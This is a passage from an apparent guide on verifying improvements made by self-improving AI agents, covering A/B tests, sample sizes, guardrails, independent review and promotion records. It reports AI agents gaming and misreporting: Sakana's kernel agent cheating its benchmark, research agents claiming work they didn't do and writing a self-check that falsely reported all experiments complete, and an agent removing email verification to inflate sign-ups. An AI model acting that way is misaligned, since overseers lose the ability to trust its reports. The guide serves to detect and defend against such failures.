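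Cost can be a guardrail too. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent. A new version scored 0.944 on one set of test tasks, compared with 0.927 for the incumbent, and both scored 1.000 on a held-out set. The gate rejected the new version because it cost 2.02 times as much to run, above the limit of 1.5 times. The same rule works for a live service, though this example used only test tasks.

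Changes that aren't meant to raise the target metric, such as security fixes and code cleanup, need only pass the guardrails, which require that no important metric falls by more than its limit. Requiring every change to increase sign-ups, for example, would block all of these changes.

#### Logging and random assignment

A logging fault can look like an improvement. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a metric that double-counted events on days when experiment versions rotated. An agent investigating the odd figures found the cause in ten minutes.

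An A/A test, which gives both groups the same version, can catch such faults. With a 5 percent significance threshold, about one A/A test in 20 should find a difference. If many more do, something is wrong with the logging, the assignment or the statistics.

The group sizes are also worth checking. If a test meant to split 60,800 visitors evenly produces groups of 30,900 and 29,900, chance would cause an imbalance that large only about once in 20,000 tests. The new version may be crashing before it records some visitors, in which case the remaining visitors in the two groups are no longer comparable.

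Random assignment balances other influences between the groups on average. A holiday or an advertising campaign affects both groups, so it can't explain a difference between them. The website guide *Design of experiments* explains the theory. However, random assignment doesn't stop the groups from affecting each other. On a booking site with few rooms, extra bookings by visitors with the new version leave fewer rooms for visitors with the old one. This reduces bookings in the old version's group and makes the new version look better than it is.

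#### Duration and exposure

The agent shouldn't be able to change a live test's duration once the test has begun, because it could stop on a day when the results happen to look good. In *AgenticRecTune* (2026), an agent chooses the share of traffic, the control group and the length of each live test, but a person must review these settings before the test starts. Fixing the settings at that point still lets the agent choose them. A test designed for early stopping, such as PACE, is an alternative to a fixed duration.

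Showing a change to only a small share of visitors at first limits the damage from a serious fault. Suppose a site has 1,000 visitors a day, 5 percent of visitors normally sign up, and 100 visitors see the new version on the first day. If none of the 100 signs up, the sign-up form is probably broken, since a working form would give that result only 0.6 percent of the time. Small improvements take far longer to detect, so the share of visitors who see the new version should rise to about half once testing has ruled out the obvious dangers.

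#### A group that keeps the old version

Some harm appears only after the test has ended. A page that overstates what the product does might raise sign-ups this week and cancellations next month. If 5 or 10 percent of users stay on the old version, the team can later compare cancellation rates between the two versions.

This group is especially useful in a loop. Suppose an agent makes 20 promotions in a quarter, and the measured gains add up to 15 percent. Some of the promotions are false, and the gains from the others are probably overstated. The team can measure the combined effect of all 20 by comparing everyone else with a group that still has the version from the start of the quarter. The drawback is that members of this group miss three months of real improvements, and the team has to keep the old version running. Security fixes should go to both groups.

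### How many visitors a test needs

Kohavi and colleagues recommend a simple formula for the number of visitors in each of two equal groups:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest change worth detecting and σ² is the variance of the metric across visitors. For a yes-or-no outcome such as signing up, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the signup rate. The factor of 16 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of size δ at the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

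Suppose 5.0 percent of visitors sign up, and the team wants to detect a rise to 5.5 percent. Then σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and δ is 0.005:

n = 16 × 0.0475 / 0.005² = 30,400

The two groups together need 60,800 visitors, which takes 61 days at 1,000 visitors a day. Because the formula squares δ, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many visitors.

| Rise from 5.0% to | Visitors per group | Days at 1,000 visitors a day | Days at 100,000 a day |
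|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 7,600 | 16 | 1 |
| 5.5% | 30,400 | 61 | 1 |
| 5.1% | 760,000 | 1,520 | 16 |

Even a busy site should run the test for at least a week, so that it covers every day of the week.

These figures assume that half of the visitors see each version. If only 10 percent see the new one, detecting the rise to 5.5 percent takes about 169 days instead of 61. It takes just as long if only 10 percent are left on the old version, so on a small site a group of that size can reveal large delayed effects but not small ones.

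Published tests are often far too small. Kohavi and two colleagues discuss one that reported a 337 percent rise in conversions, after 12 of 75 visitors converted on the new page and 3 of 82 on the old. Detecting even a 10 percent rise on that site would take 41,642 visitors per group. With about 80 per group, the chance of detecting it was 3 percent. In tens of thousands of tests at companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, none of the three researchers had seen a change raise conversions by anything near 337 percent. They suggest treating such surprising results as probably wrong until someone replicates them.

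### An agent that proposes a change every hour

A site with 1,000 visitors a day needs 61 days for one test, so it can run about six a year. An agent that proposes a change every hour makes 1,464 proposals during a single test. In one hour, the site gets about 42 visitors and roughly one sign-up in each group.

Shorter tests don't solve the problem. A one-day test on this site has a 5.5 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 5.0 to 5.5 percent, and a 2.5 percent chance of passing a change that does nothing. If one proposal in ten is a real improvement of that size and the rest do nothing, the false-promotion formula shows that 80 percent of the changes that pass will do nothing. The real improvements that pass will also look much larger than they are, because a one-day result is significant only if the measured rise is at least 2.7 percentage points, more than five times the true rise.

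Very large sites can run many tests at once. According to Kohavi and colleagues, the larger companies start more than 100 new treatments every business day. One visitor can take part in several tests if the tests concern different parts of the site. Running tests in parallel helps less when an agent keeps editing the same form, because each edit builds on the last.

Most teams, then, have too few live visitors to test each of the agent's proposals separately. The two main ways to deal with this are to filter the proposals first with a test that needs few or no live visitors, or to test many changes together.

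#### Filtering before the live test

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that propose and test changes to YouTube's video recommendation models in two loops. In the fast loop, an agent trains candidate models and scores them on recorded data. In the slow loop, a second agent ranks the candidates once a day, chooses which to try on real users and ends unpromising experiments. The live results take days or weeks. Both agents can read them in a shared journal, so the first agent can avoid changes that looked good on recorded data but failed with users. The system has led to several launches on YouTube.

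The filter is only as good as its score is at predicting live results. After a few dozen live tests, a team can check whether candidates with higher scores did better. If they didn't, running the agent more will only produce more candidates that do well on the wrong score.

#### Testing many changes together

Suppose an agent has ten changes that would each raise a 5 percent sign-up rate by 0.1 percentage points. At 1,000 visitors a day, testing each change separately would take 1,520 days. If their effects add up, all ten together would raise the rate to 6 percent, which would take 16 days to detect.

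*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents at Meta that improved the model that ranks the suggestions people see when they tap a search bar. In 31 days, the agents finished 1,097 experiments on recorded data and kept 325 changes. Meta then ran one A/B test of the resulting model. Searches rose by 0.23 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.08 to 0.38 percent.

This is good evidence that the final model was better, particularly as it also beat a refreshed version of the old one. Without that comparison, newer training data might have explained the gain. But the test can't show that all 325 changes helped, because the good changes could outweigh harmful ones. Li and colleagues call the changes "search decisions", and some of those in the final model had worsened the offline score.

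The live test also showed that the new model made the suggestions appear more slowly, a problem the agents hadn't been looking for. Speed was one of Meta's guardrails, but Meta accepted the delay in exchange for the extra searches.

An earlier version of the system shows why the offline test needs checking against live data. Its score gave too much credit for predicting clicks on obvious results, where the user was only trying to reach a particular page. Improvements in that score didn't reliably carry over to real users, so Li and colleagues gave 70 percent of the weight to what people did after clicking, because earlier live results had tracked that behavior more closely.

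Public evidence of this kind is still scarce. *Most "self-improving" AI agents don't actually improve* looked at nine loops in production and found only two whose owners had disclosed enough to confirm a check against real-world data. One belongs to Replit, which makes coding tools. Replit tests its agent's changes in simulated use and then in an A/B test, before a person decides whether to release them. The other seven loops may have checks that their owners haven't described.

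### When an A/B test isn't possible

Sometimes a team can't divide its users, or has too few of them. The main alternatives answer different questions.

| Method | How it works | What it is good for | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Visitors get the old or new version at random | Measuring how a change affects behaviour | Novelty, delayed harm, groups that affect each other |
| Before-and-after comparison | The team compares the metric before and after the release | Large, sudden effects | Season, campaigns, other releases |
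| Replayed traffic | Both versions process the same recorded requests | Speed, errors, computing cost | Recorded users can't react to the new version |
| Staged release | A growing share of users or machines gets the new version | Catching serious faults early | Small effects, changes in who is using the service |

If the sign-up rate rises every January, an agent that edits the page on New Year's Day will appear to have raised it. Comparing with the previous January helps, but the product and its visitors have changed since then. If an agent releases something every hour, comparing daily figures before and after a change can't isolate its effect, because 24 changes fall between one day's figure and the next. Kohavi (2016) warns that users of Microsoft's testing platform had learned to trust its results and didn't realise that uncontrolled comparisons deserve much less trust.

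A before-and-after comparison can still be persuasive when the effect is very large. The second confirmed loop in *Most "self-improving" AI agents don't actually improve* is an OpenAI agent that drafts tax returns. At launch, about a quarter of its drafts were at least 75 percent correct. Over the next six weeks, accountants explained where and why they disagreed with the agent, and that share rose to 86 percent. The returns may have become easier, but they would have had to become much easier to explain the whole rise.

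**Novelty.** Regular users may click on a new button out of curiosity and ignore it a week later. They may also struggle with a better layout at first because they are used to the old one. An A/B test that ends after two days can overstate the button's benefit and understate the layout's. Plotting the difference between the groups for each week shows whether it is fading or growing. Results for first-time visitors also help, because those visitors never used the old version.

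All four methods can miss **delayed harm** if the team stops measuring too soon. Leaving a group on the old version is the best protection, because it allows a fair comparison for as long as the group lasts.

**Changing shares in a staged release.** Suppose a team increases the new version's share of visitors from 10 to 50 percent as a sale begins. A larger fraction of the new version's visitors then arrive during the sale, when people may sign up more often, so its overall sign-up rate can be higher even if the two versions do equally well every day. Comparing the groups within each day and then combining the differences avoids this.

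#### Changes to computer systems

Replayed traffic and staged releases work better for infrastructure, where the results don't depend on people's curiosity or trust. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that writes and improves algorithms, found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A poor assignment can leave a machine with spare memory it can't use because it has no processor time left, or the reverse. Google first tested the rule in a simulator built from past workloads, then released it across its data centres and measured the effect there. According to Google Cloud, the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

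That is a small percentage of a very large amount, and Google can measure unused capacity directly. But the published figure has no margin of error, and a simple before-and-after comparison would also pick up changes in the machines and the workload. AlphaEvolve has since become a regular part of Google's infrastructure work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system cut write amplification in the Spanner database by 20 percent, so the database writes less data to storage for each request.

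Google releases other scheduling changes in stages. *LAVA* (2024), a paper on placing virtual machines, describes the first stage as a canary deployment, in which a small part of the system runs the new software before the rest does. This tests the complete system, including the machine-learning model inside the scheduler.

When individual decisions affect one another, the team has to compare larger units. Microsoft introduced software that recommends where to put racks of servers in a data centre. Each placement limits the later ones, so comparing single placements would be meaningless. *Online Rack Placement in Large-Scale Data Centers* (2025) compares whole data centres, using the software's gradual rollout across Microsoft's fleet to estimate its effect on wasted power. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the sites that adopted the software first may have differed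 in other ways.

### When the metric rewards the wrong thing

When Park and Choi's agent removed email verification, the counter recorded a gain. In one run, the judge model rejected the edit because it would only bring in unverified accounts. The experiment counted that rejection as one of the judge's three mistakes on good edits, though many website owners would agree with the judge. Excluding that rejection, the judge wrongly rejected two of seven good edits.

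A perfectly run A/B test would have the same error as the counter, because more visitors and better randomisation would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

The remedy is to measure something closer to what the sign-ups are for, such as the number of people still using the service a month later. That number should be per visitor, not per account. Suppose each version gets 1,000 visitors:

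| | Accounts | Still active after a month | Active share of accounts | Active users per 1,000 visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With verification | 50 | 40 | 80% | 40 |
| Without, first possibility | 60 | 42 | 70% | 42 |
| Without, second possibility | 60 | 38 | 63% | 38 |

In both cases, sign-ups rise by a fifth and the active share of accounts falls. Only the last column distinguishes them. Removing verification gains two active users in the first case and loses two in the second. A real test would need far more visitors to tell these apart. If fake accounts also cause damage, such as spam, the test needs a guardrail metric for it.

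The share of visitors still active after a month is a better metric than sign-ups, but it takes longer to measure. If that share is 2.0 percent, detecting a rise to 2.2 percent requires 78,400 visitors per group. With 1,000 visitors a day split between two groups, that takes 157 days, plus a month to see whether the last visitors stay active. Detecting the same relative rise in sign-ups takes 61 days. A team may reasonably use sign-ups to judge routine changes and use the slower metric only for comparisons with the group it keeps on the old version long term.

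A person should review changes such as removing a confirmation step, a warning or a price notice, even if more people then complete the form. These removals are often the easiest way to raise the completion count, and an agent that sees only that count has no reason to avoid them.

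## Having someone else confirm the result

A team can run every check described so far and still be wrong, because the same people chose the metric, wrote the scoring program and set up the logging. If the logging counts some sign-ups twice, it will do so again when the team repeats the test. Someone with different data and code is less likely to get the same wrong answer.

### Degrees of independence

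Two checks are independent to the extent that a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the other.

| Who checks | What they can catch | What they probably share with the first check |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in a new session | Slips that the agent had already talked itself into accepting | The model's gaps in knowledge, the files, the test data |
| A different model | Some of the first model's own blind spots | Mistakes common to most models, the files, the test data |
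| A person in the same team | Broken rules that nobody wrote down, changes that users would hate | The team's metric, logging and scoring program |
| An outside group with its own data and code | Faults in the team's data, logging and scoring program | Anything both groups took from the same place, such as a flawed public benchmark |

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared review by the same model in a new session with review by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a total of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then reviewed them in new sessions. Two Opus reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85.

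The mixed pair may have done better just because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as Opus found in two. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance. The results are also noisy. Opus found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three rounds of reviews, and the comparison above uses the round with 56. Song matched findings to errors with a program and didn't check the matches by hand. In Sion and April's experiment with test writing, a new session helped but another company's model didn't.

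The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Opus missed 94 of the 150 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were unrelated, they would have had about 54 in common (150 × 94/150 × 86/150), but they had 65.

Other studies also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' mistakes are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge, one built only to make decisions. Comparing answers won't expose such errors because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, a mistake that models share and hold consistently produces no contradiction to detect.

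Two approvals can be little better than one if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two judge models passes 20 percent of bad candidates. Only 4 percent will get past both if the judges' errors are unrelated, but if they are always wrong about the same candidates, 20 percent will, because the second judge catches nothing the first missed.

### How to run an outside check

1. Write the claim so that it can fail, and agree in advance on what would count as confirmation. "The new page raises sign-ups per visitor by at least 5 percent" will do. "The new page is better" won't.
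2. Hand over the candidate, the incumbent, the claim, the specification and the raw logs. Leave out the agent's explanation of why the change works, since confident wording can sway a reviewer.
3. Have the outside group build both versions from source and write its own scoring program.
4. Rerun the original test, then repeat the comparison on new data. If the rerun fails, the original result was wrong or the handover left something out. If only the new data disagree, the gain may have been luck, or may depend on the original data.
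5. Compare the candidate with a strong baseline, such as the incumbent with the same computing budget, or the best simple alternative.
6. Publish the result either way. A change that passes by luck looks convincing if nobody hears about the similar ones that failed.

The new test usually has to be larger than the first because the true gain is probably smaller than the reported one, due to the winner's curse. Finding no gain in a small test is very weak evidence against the claim.

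### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's, the standard library for this work. It also published the kernels, so anyone could test them. The same month, Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels, and that some were bogus because the agent had found a way to cheat the evaluation.

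Sakana admitted the problem in a statement reprinted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company said its system could find other exploits too, and that it had closed many of the loopholes. It promised to revise its paper and apologised for the oversight.

Sakana had used KernelBench, a public set of tasks maintained by the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab. The lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later described the usual tricks. In one, the kernel does nothing, but it passes if the memory where the checking program looks for the answer still holds the correct one from an earlier calculation. In another, the agent writes a kernel, but the agent's program never calls it and uses an existing library instead.

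In September 2025 Sakana published a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first ran a newer version of the agent on 200 of the old KernelBench tasks. Its average speed-up was 3.13 times, but fell to 1.49 times once they excluded the flawed tasks. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The new benchmark tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values, and measures its running time in more than one way. It also covers the calculations models need during training, which KernelBench left out.

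In March 2026, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* gave the original kernels a further review, using a language model to look for cheating. The review started with Sakana's fastest correct kernel for each of 59 tasks and moved to the next fastest whenever the model rejected one. After 450 reviews, 52 tasks had an acceptable kernel, and these kernels were on average 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch. The speeds came from Sakana's own timings, so the review confirmed which kernels did the required computation but not how fast they ran.

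The same paper describes a check that doesn't rely on anyone's test, which is to calculate the shortest time the hardware allows for a task. If a chip can move 3 terabytes a second and a task has to move 3 gigabytes, no kernel that does the whole task can finish in under a millisecond. In the paper's experiments, this check rarely caught anything, because most of the illegitimate kernels were still slower than the limit. It worked better alongside the language model and a search for programs that only called existing libraries. Without the three checks, one agent's average speed-up would have been 5.34 times instead of 2.85.

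An outside group that had only rerun Sakana's kernels on KernelBench would have got the same false results.

### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Software projects have had outside reviewers for decades. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wanted to know how many patches (code changes) that pass the tests are good enough to accept. Its staff first reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. METR then ran a larger comparison with real maintainers, the people who decide which patches go into a project, and published it in March 2026 as *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*.

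Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The patches came from 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and nearly all of them had passed its automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people that the projects had accepted years before. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

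The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of those 47. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would score 50. Before this adjustment, the models scored 35 points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests, and after it they still scored 24 points lower. The maintainers rejected some patches over style, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

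The size of the gap depends heavily on the 68 percent figure, which comes from only 47 patches. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent, which, given METR's averages, implies a gap of about 16 to 30 points. The maintainers were clearly stricter than the tests, but it is uncertain by how much.

METR leaves open whether the models could have done better. Each had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. Newer models may also write patches that maintainers like more.

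### AI-written papers and the records behind them

Agents can now write research papers without help. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University and published in October, tested whether the work behind such papers is real. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers and listed what a good version of each would have to show. Nine agents attempted all 15, producing 135 papers. Each agent could use the internet, had no time limit, and had to hand in its code and logs.

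None of the 135 papers met all the requirements, and 114 failed the integrity check, which asks whether the paper is true to the work. A paper can fail in several ways at once:

| Problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't do | 68 |
| Fixed values presented as computed results | 2 |

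A paper fails if it fails even one item. If passing 90 percent of the items were enough, 104 papers would still fail. All 21 papers that passed every item came from three agents: GPT-6 Astra (11 of its 15 papers), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4).

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that the agents had checked their own work leniently in 58 of them. In one, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to confirm that every experiment had run, but gave it the same incomplete schedule, so the program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete.

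#### What the manuscript doesn't reveal

Someone who reads only the paper can't see when the code does something different. Lee and colleagues always gave their judge the code and logs, so their results don't show how many of the 114 an ordinary reader would have caught. An earlier Carnegie Mellon study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), measured the difference by having a language model look for faults such as using test scores to choose which experiments to report. The model was right 51 percent of the time with the paper alone and 74 percent with the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives later figures of 53.7 and 81.5 percent, on a set of cases where guessing would score 50 percent.

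Suppose the model is as likely to flag sound research as it is to pass flawed research. If it finds no problems, the odds that the research is sound are multiplied by about 1.2 when it reviews only the paper, and by 4.4 when it also reviews the records.

Checking the numbers against the records takes more than finding each number in the files. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) manually traced 211 reported results from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers. They found no support for 53, but 47 of those numbers did appear in the agent's files as results for something else. One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that came from the baseline.

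In this study, a program that only searched the files for each number accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a better program, which also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the results file. It then tries slightly different numbers to see whether they would match just as well. Of the 85 results it approved, 78 were right. But most of the results it didn't approve were right too, so a person needs to check those. It would be simpler to have a program copy the numbers from the results files into the paper, so that the agent never retypes them.

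#### How far to trust the count of 114

*Into the Unknown* used GPT-6 Astra, its best-scoring agent, as the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12 where GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Claude was most lenient with papers by Anthropic's models, though that could be chance. Both judges failed most of the 30 papers and ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last.

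### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a small program can do most of an outside reviewer's job. A proof assistant such as Lean is a language for writing proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. The checker is small, and people can inspect it or write a second one to compare. If the checker accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the stated assumptions, regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is.

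A person still has to read the statement and the assumptions. Suppose an agent proves that the booking program never accepts two overlapping bookings for the same room. The proof covers every possible pair, while the browser tests try only a handful. But a program that refuses all bookings also satisfies the theorem, so the theorem has to include the requirement that the program accepts any valid booking for a free room. An agent could also add an assumption that makes the proof easier, so it's worth having the proof assistant list everything the proof relies on.

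No proof can show that the new booking page brings in more customers, because that depends on how people behave, and a theorem about their behavior would rest on assumptions that could be wrong. Nor does a proof about the program show that the live site runs the version that was proved. Proof can replace testing for the parts of a change that someone can define exactly, but the rest needs evidence from use.

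### Slow, costly and inconsistent

The usual objections to outside review are reasonable, and the last one has numbers behind it. Reviewers agree much more often on some questions than on others:

| Question | Who answered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Should this patch, which the project once accepted, go in? | METR's maintainers, compared with the original decision | 68% |
| Does this paper pass the integrity check? | Two judge models, on 30 papers | 73% |
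| Does this number come from the result that the paper names? | Two people, on 48 numbers | 98% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since people are more likely to agree by chance on some questions than on others. The 98 percent figure also comes after one of the two people corrected four labels that broke the written rules. Still, narrow questions about records seem to get more consistent answers than broad questions about quality. An outside reviewer should get as many narrow questions as possible, and the broad ones should go to more than one person.

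How to combine two reviewers' opinions depends on whether it is worse to accept a bad change or to reject a good one. Suppose each reviewer accepts 68 percent of good changes and 20 percent of bad ones, and that they err independently.

| Rule | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 68% | 20% |
| Either of two accepts | 90% | 36% |
| Both accept | 46% | 4% |

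Requiring both gives much stronger evidence for what gets through, but it turns away more than half of the good changes.

Checking can take far less time than the work itself. The agents in *Into the Unknown* took 1,943 hours to produce their papers, and the automated judge took 63 hours to grade them, or about 28 minutes per paper. The 63 hours don't include the time scientists spent on the requirements, which somebody would have to rewrite for a new problem. Live replications are slower because a second site needs weeks of its own visitor traffic.

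A team can't have outsiders recheck every change an agent promotes, but it can have them recheck a sample. If they recheck 20 of 200 promoted changes and find that 5 brought no gain, the best estimate is that a quarter of all 200 brought no gain. With only 20 checked, the true share could be anywhere from 9 to 49 percent. The team should draw the sample at random, because changes hand-picked as good examples will probably do better than the rest.

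## Deciding, recording and reversing a promotion

No single check is enough to decide whether to adopt a change, so a team needs a rule for combining checks. Suppose an agent works on the room-booking site's chat assistant. In one month it proposes 40 changes to the assistant's prompt, tools and web page, and reports them all as improvements. The team runs its checks in order, and only proposals that pass one check go on to the next.

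| Check | Proposals checked | Passed | Cost per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored result | 40 | 34 | $0.10 |
| Browser test | 34 | 27 | $2 |
| Paired test against the incumbent | 27 | 9 | $20 |
| Sealed audit | 9 | 6 | $30 |
| Review by a person | 6 | 5 | $50 |
| Live test on half of the visitors | 5 | 3 | Two weeks of traffic |

The verified improvement rate is the share of all proposals confirmed by evidence from outside the agent. Here it is 7.5 percent (3 of 40), while the self-reported rate is 100 percent (40 of 40).

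### Cheap checks first, more checks where mistakes cost more

Running the first five checks in this order costs $1,182, compared with $4,084 for running all five on all 40 proposals. The order saves proportionally more time, since five live tests take ten weeks and 40 would take 80.

If a proposal has to pass every check, and proposals fail the checks for unrelated reasons, the cheapest order is from lowest to highest cost per rejection. The browser test costs $2 and rejects 21 percent of the proposals it's run on, or about $10 per rejection. The paired test costs $30 per rejection and the sealed audit $90. An expensive check can therefore belong early if it rejects nearly every proposal. The sealed audit should stay late in any case, to limit how much its results reveal.

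A change that passes an early check often fails the next one. In *CoTrace* (2026), a system that improves command-line agents, 17 candidates won a search on one set of tasks, but only 9 of them improved the score on the separate tasks that decided promotions. When the researchers removed the promotion rule from one chain of edits to a small model's harness, the score fell from 26.7 percent to zero in five rounds. With the rule, it stayed between 23 and 29 percent.

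How many checks a change needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a real improvement is worth G and a false one costs H. Promotion makes sense if the chance c that the improvement is real satisfies

c > H / (G + H)

In the example, three of the five changes that reach the live test turn out to be real improvements, so c is about 60 percent before the test. Skipping the test would make sense only if a mistake did less than 1.5 times as much harm as a real improvement does good. If a mistake could do 50 times as much harm, c would have to exceed 98 percent to justify skipping the test.

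| Change to the assistant | Result of a mistake | Checks before promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling error | Little harm, easy to reverse | Stored result, existing tests |
| Rewrite the prompt | Worse answers until somebody notices | All six in the example |
| Change how it charges cards | Wrong payments | All six, plus an outside review |

### Promote, reject or undecided

If a check doesn't show whether the candidate is better or worse than the incumbent, the team should record the proposal as undecided and keep the incumbent. In the example, 18 proposals don't pass the paired test. The team rejects five because they are clearly worse than the incumbent, and records the other 13 as undecided because their wins and losses are too close to rule out luck.

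An undecided result can't count as a success, because the weakest tests leave the most proposals undecided. A test with no tasks would leave all 40 proposals undecided, and a team that promoted every proposal it hadn't rejected would promote all 40.

By the end of the month's testing, the team has promoted 3 proposals, rejected 22 and left 15 undecided. Of the undecided proposals, 13 are from the paired test, one showed no clear effect in its live test, and one was held back by the reviewer because it would email every visitor. Counting all 15 as successes would raise the improvement rate from 7.5 to 45 percent.

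PACE, the betting test, rejects a candidate if the tasks run out before the evidence is strong enough. This protects users just as well, but a log that records only "rejected" doesn't show which candidates are worth a bigger test. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training language models, gives each failed check its own consequence. A model that doesn't beat the old one by enough is rejected, a test with fewer than 500 cases leads to a new evaluation, and a missing score for the old model on the same test script blocks promotion.

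*AgentAssemble* (2026), which improves agents that assemble 3D objects, retests candidates that narrowly miss promotion. Promotion requires a lead of 1.5 standard errors over the incumbent. If a candidate's lead is between 0.5 and 1.5 standard errors, the candidate and the incumbent each get three more runs per object, and the system decides again using all of the runs. This happened once, and the candidate still failed.

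A second test also gives a worthless candidate another chance to pass by luck. Such a candidate passes a single test at 1.5 standard errors 6.7 percent of the time, and a second test raises that to about 10 percent if the extra runs double the data. The team should therefore decide before testing how close a miss must be to qualify for extra runs, and how many to add.

It can remain unclear whether a change is an improvement even after it has been promoted. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a system promoted a change to its own method of improvement. The researchers then set the criteria for a held-out check before running the old and new methods three times each. The new method scored higher on average, but three runs each were too few to rule out luck, and the researchers reported its advantage as unresolved.

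Conflicting evidence is another reason to hold a change back. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that did well in offline tests and a small A/B test, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it, and the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, which none of the tests had measured. OpenAI now allows concerns like the testers' to block a launch even when the A/B test looks good.

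### What to write down

A promotion record lets someone who wasn't there check the decision, and reverse it if necessary. For one of the three confirmed changes, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Asking how long the meeting will last before listing rooms leads to more completed bookings |
| Versions compared | The commits of the incumbent and the candidate, with the language model and settings that both used |
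| Metric and pass rule | Bookings per 100 visitors that last at least a day. Promote if the 95 percent interval is above zero after two weeks |
| Raw results | The outcome for every visitor and every test task, including crashes |
| Who ran the check | The test server, under an account the agent can't use. A named person approved the release |
| Condition for reversal | Restore the incumbent if cancellations rise by more than 2 points in any week |

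The team should write down the claim, the pass rule and the condition for reversal before it sees any results, so that it can't pick whichever metric happened to rise. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), a system that improves agents for graphical interfaces, also has the proposer predict how an edit will change the agent's behaviour on particular tasks. It promotes the edit only if later runs support each prediction more often than they contradict it, so a score that rises for an unrelated reason is not enough.

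US rules for medical software similarly use a plan fixed in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that a company submits with an AI-based device. According to a summary on Mondaq, the company can later make the listed updates without asking again, but any update that misses the plan's acceptance criteria needs a new submission.

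Records should also show when a check itself stops working. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) studies agents that revise their own written rules. Every change has an author, a reason and an approver, and the log lists checks that stopped working without an error message. The cause was usually something like an input with several items instead of one, or extra spaces around a value, so the study recommends testing each check on such inputs. It also found that the human effort of approving changes didn't shrink over time.

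### Regimes: every decision in one log

In *Regimes*, Nakajima (2026) built a loop that stores each failure, proposed repair, test result and promotion in an append-only log. The loop runs on ActiveGraph, software that derives an agent's current state from such a log. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) had introduced ActiveGraph and suggested using it for self-improvement, because a person could replay a run as it stood before the agent changed itself, but it hadn't tested the idea.

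Regimes improved an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. In each round, it sorted the agent's failures by cause, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a repair for the most common cause that a repair could reach. The repair then had to pass four checks:

1. **Static check.** A program inspects the repair without running it, for instance to see whether it imports forbidden code.
2. **Sandbox.** The repair runs in isolation without crashing.
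3. **In-sample test.** On the 50 questions used to find the failures, the targeted kind of failure becomes rarer and the overall score doesn't fall.
4. **Held-out test.** The score doesn't fall on 100 other questions.

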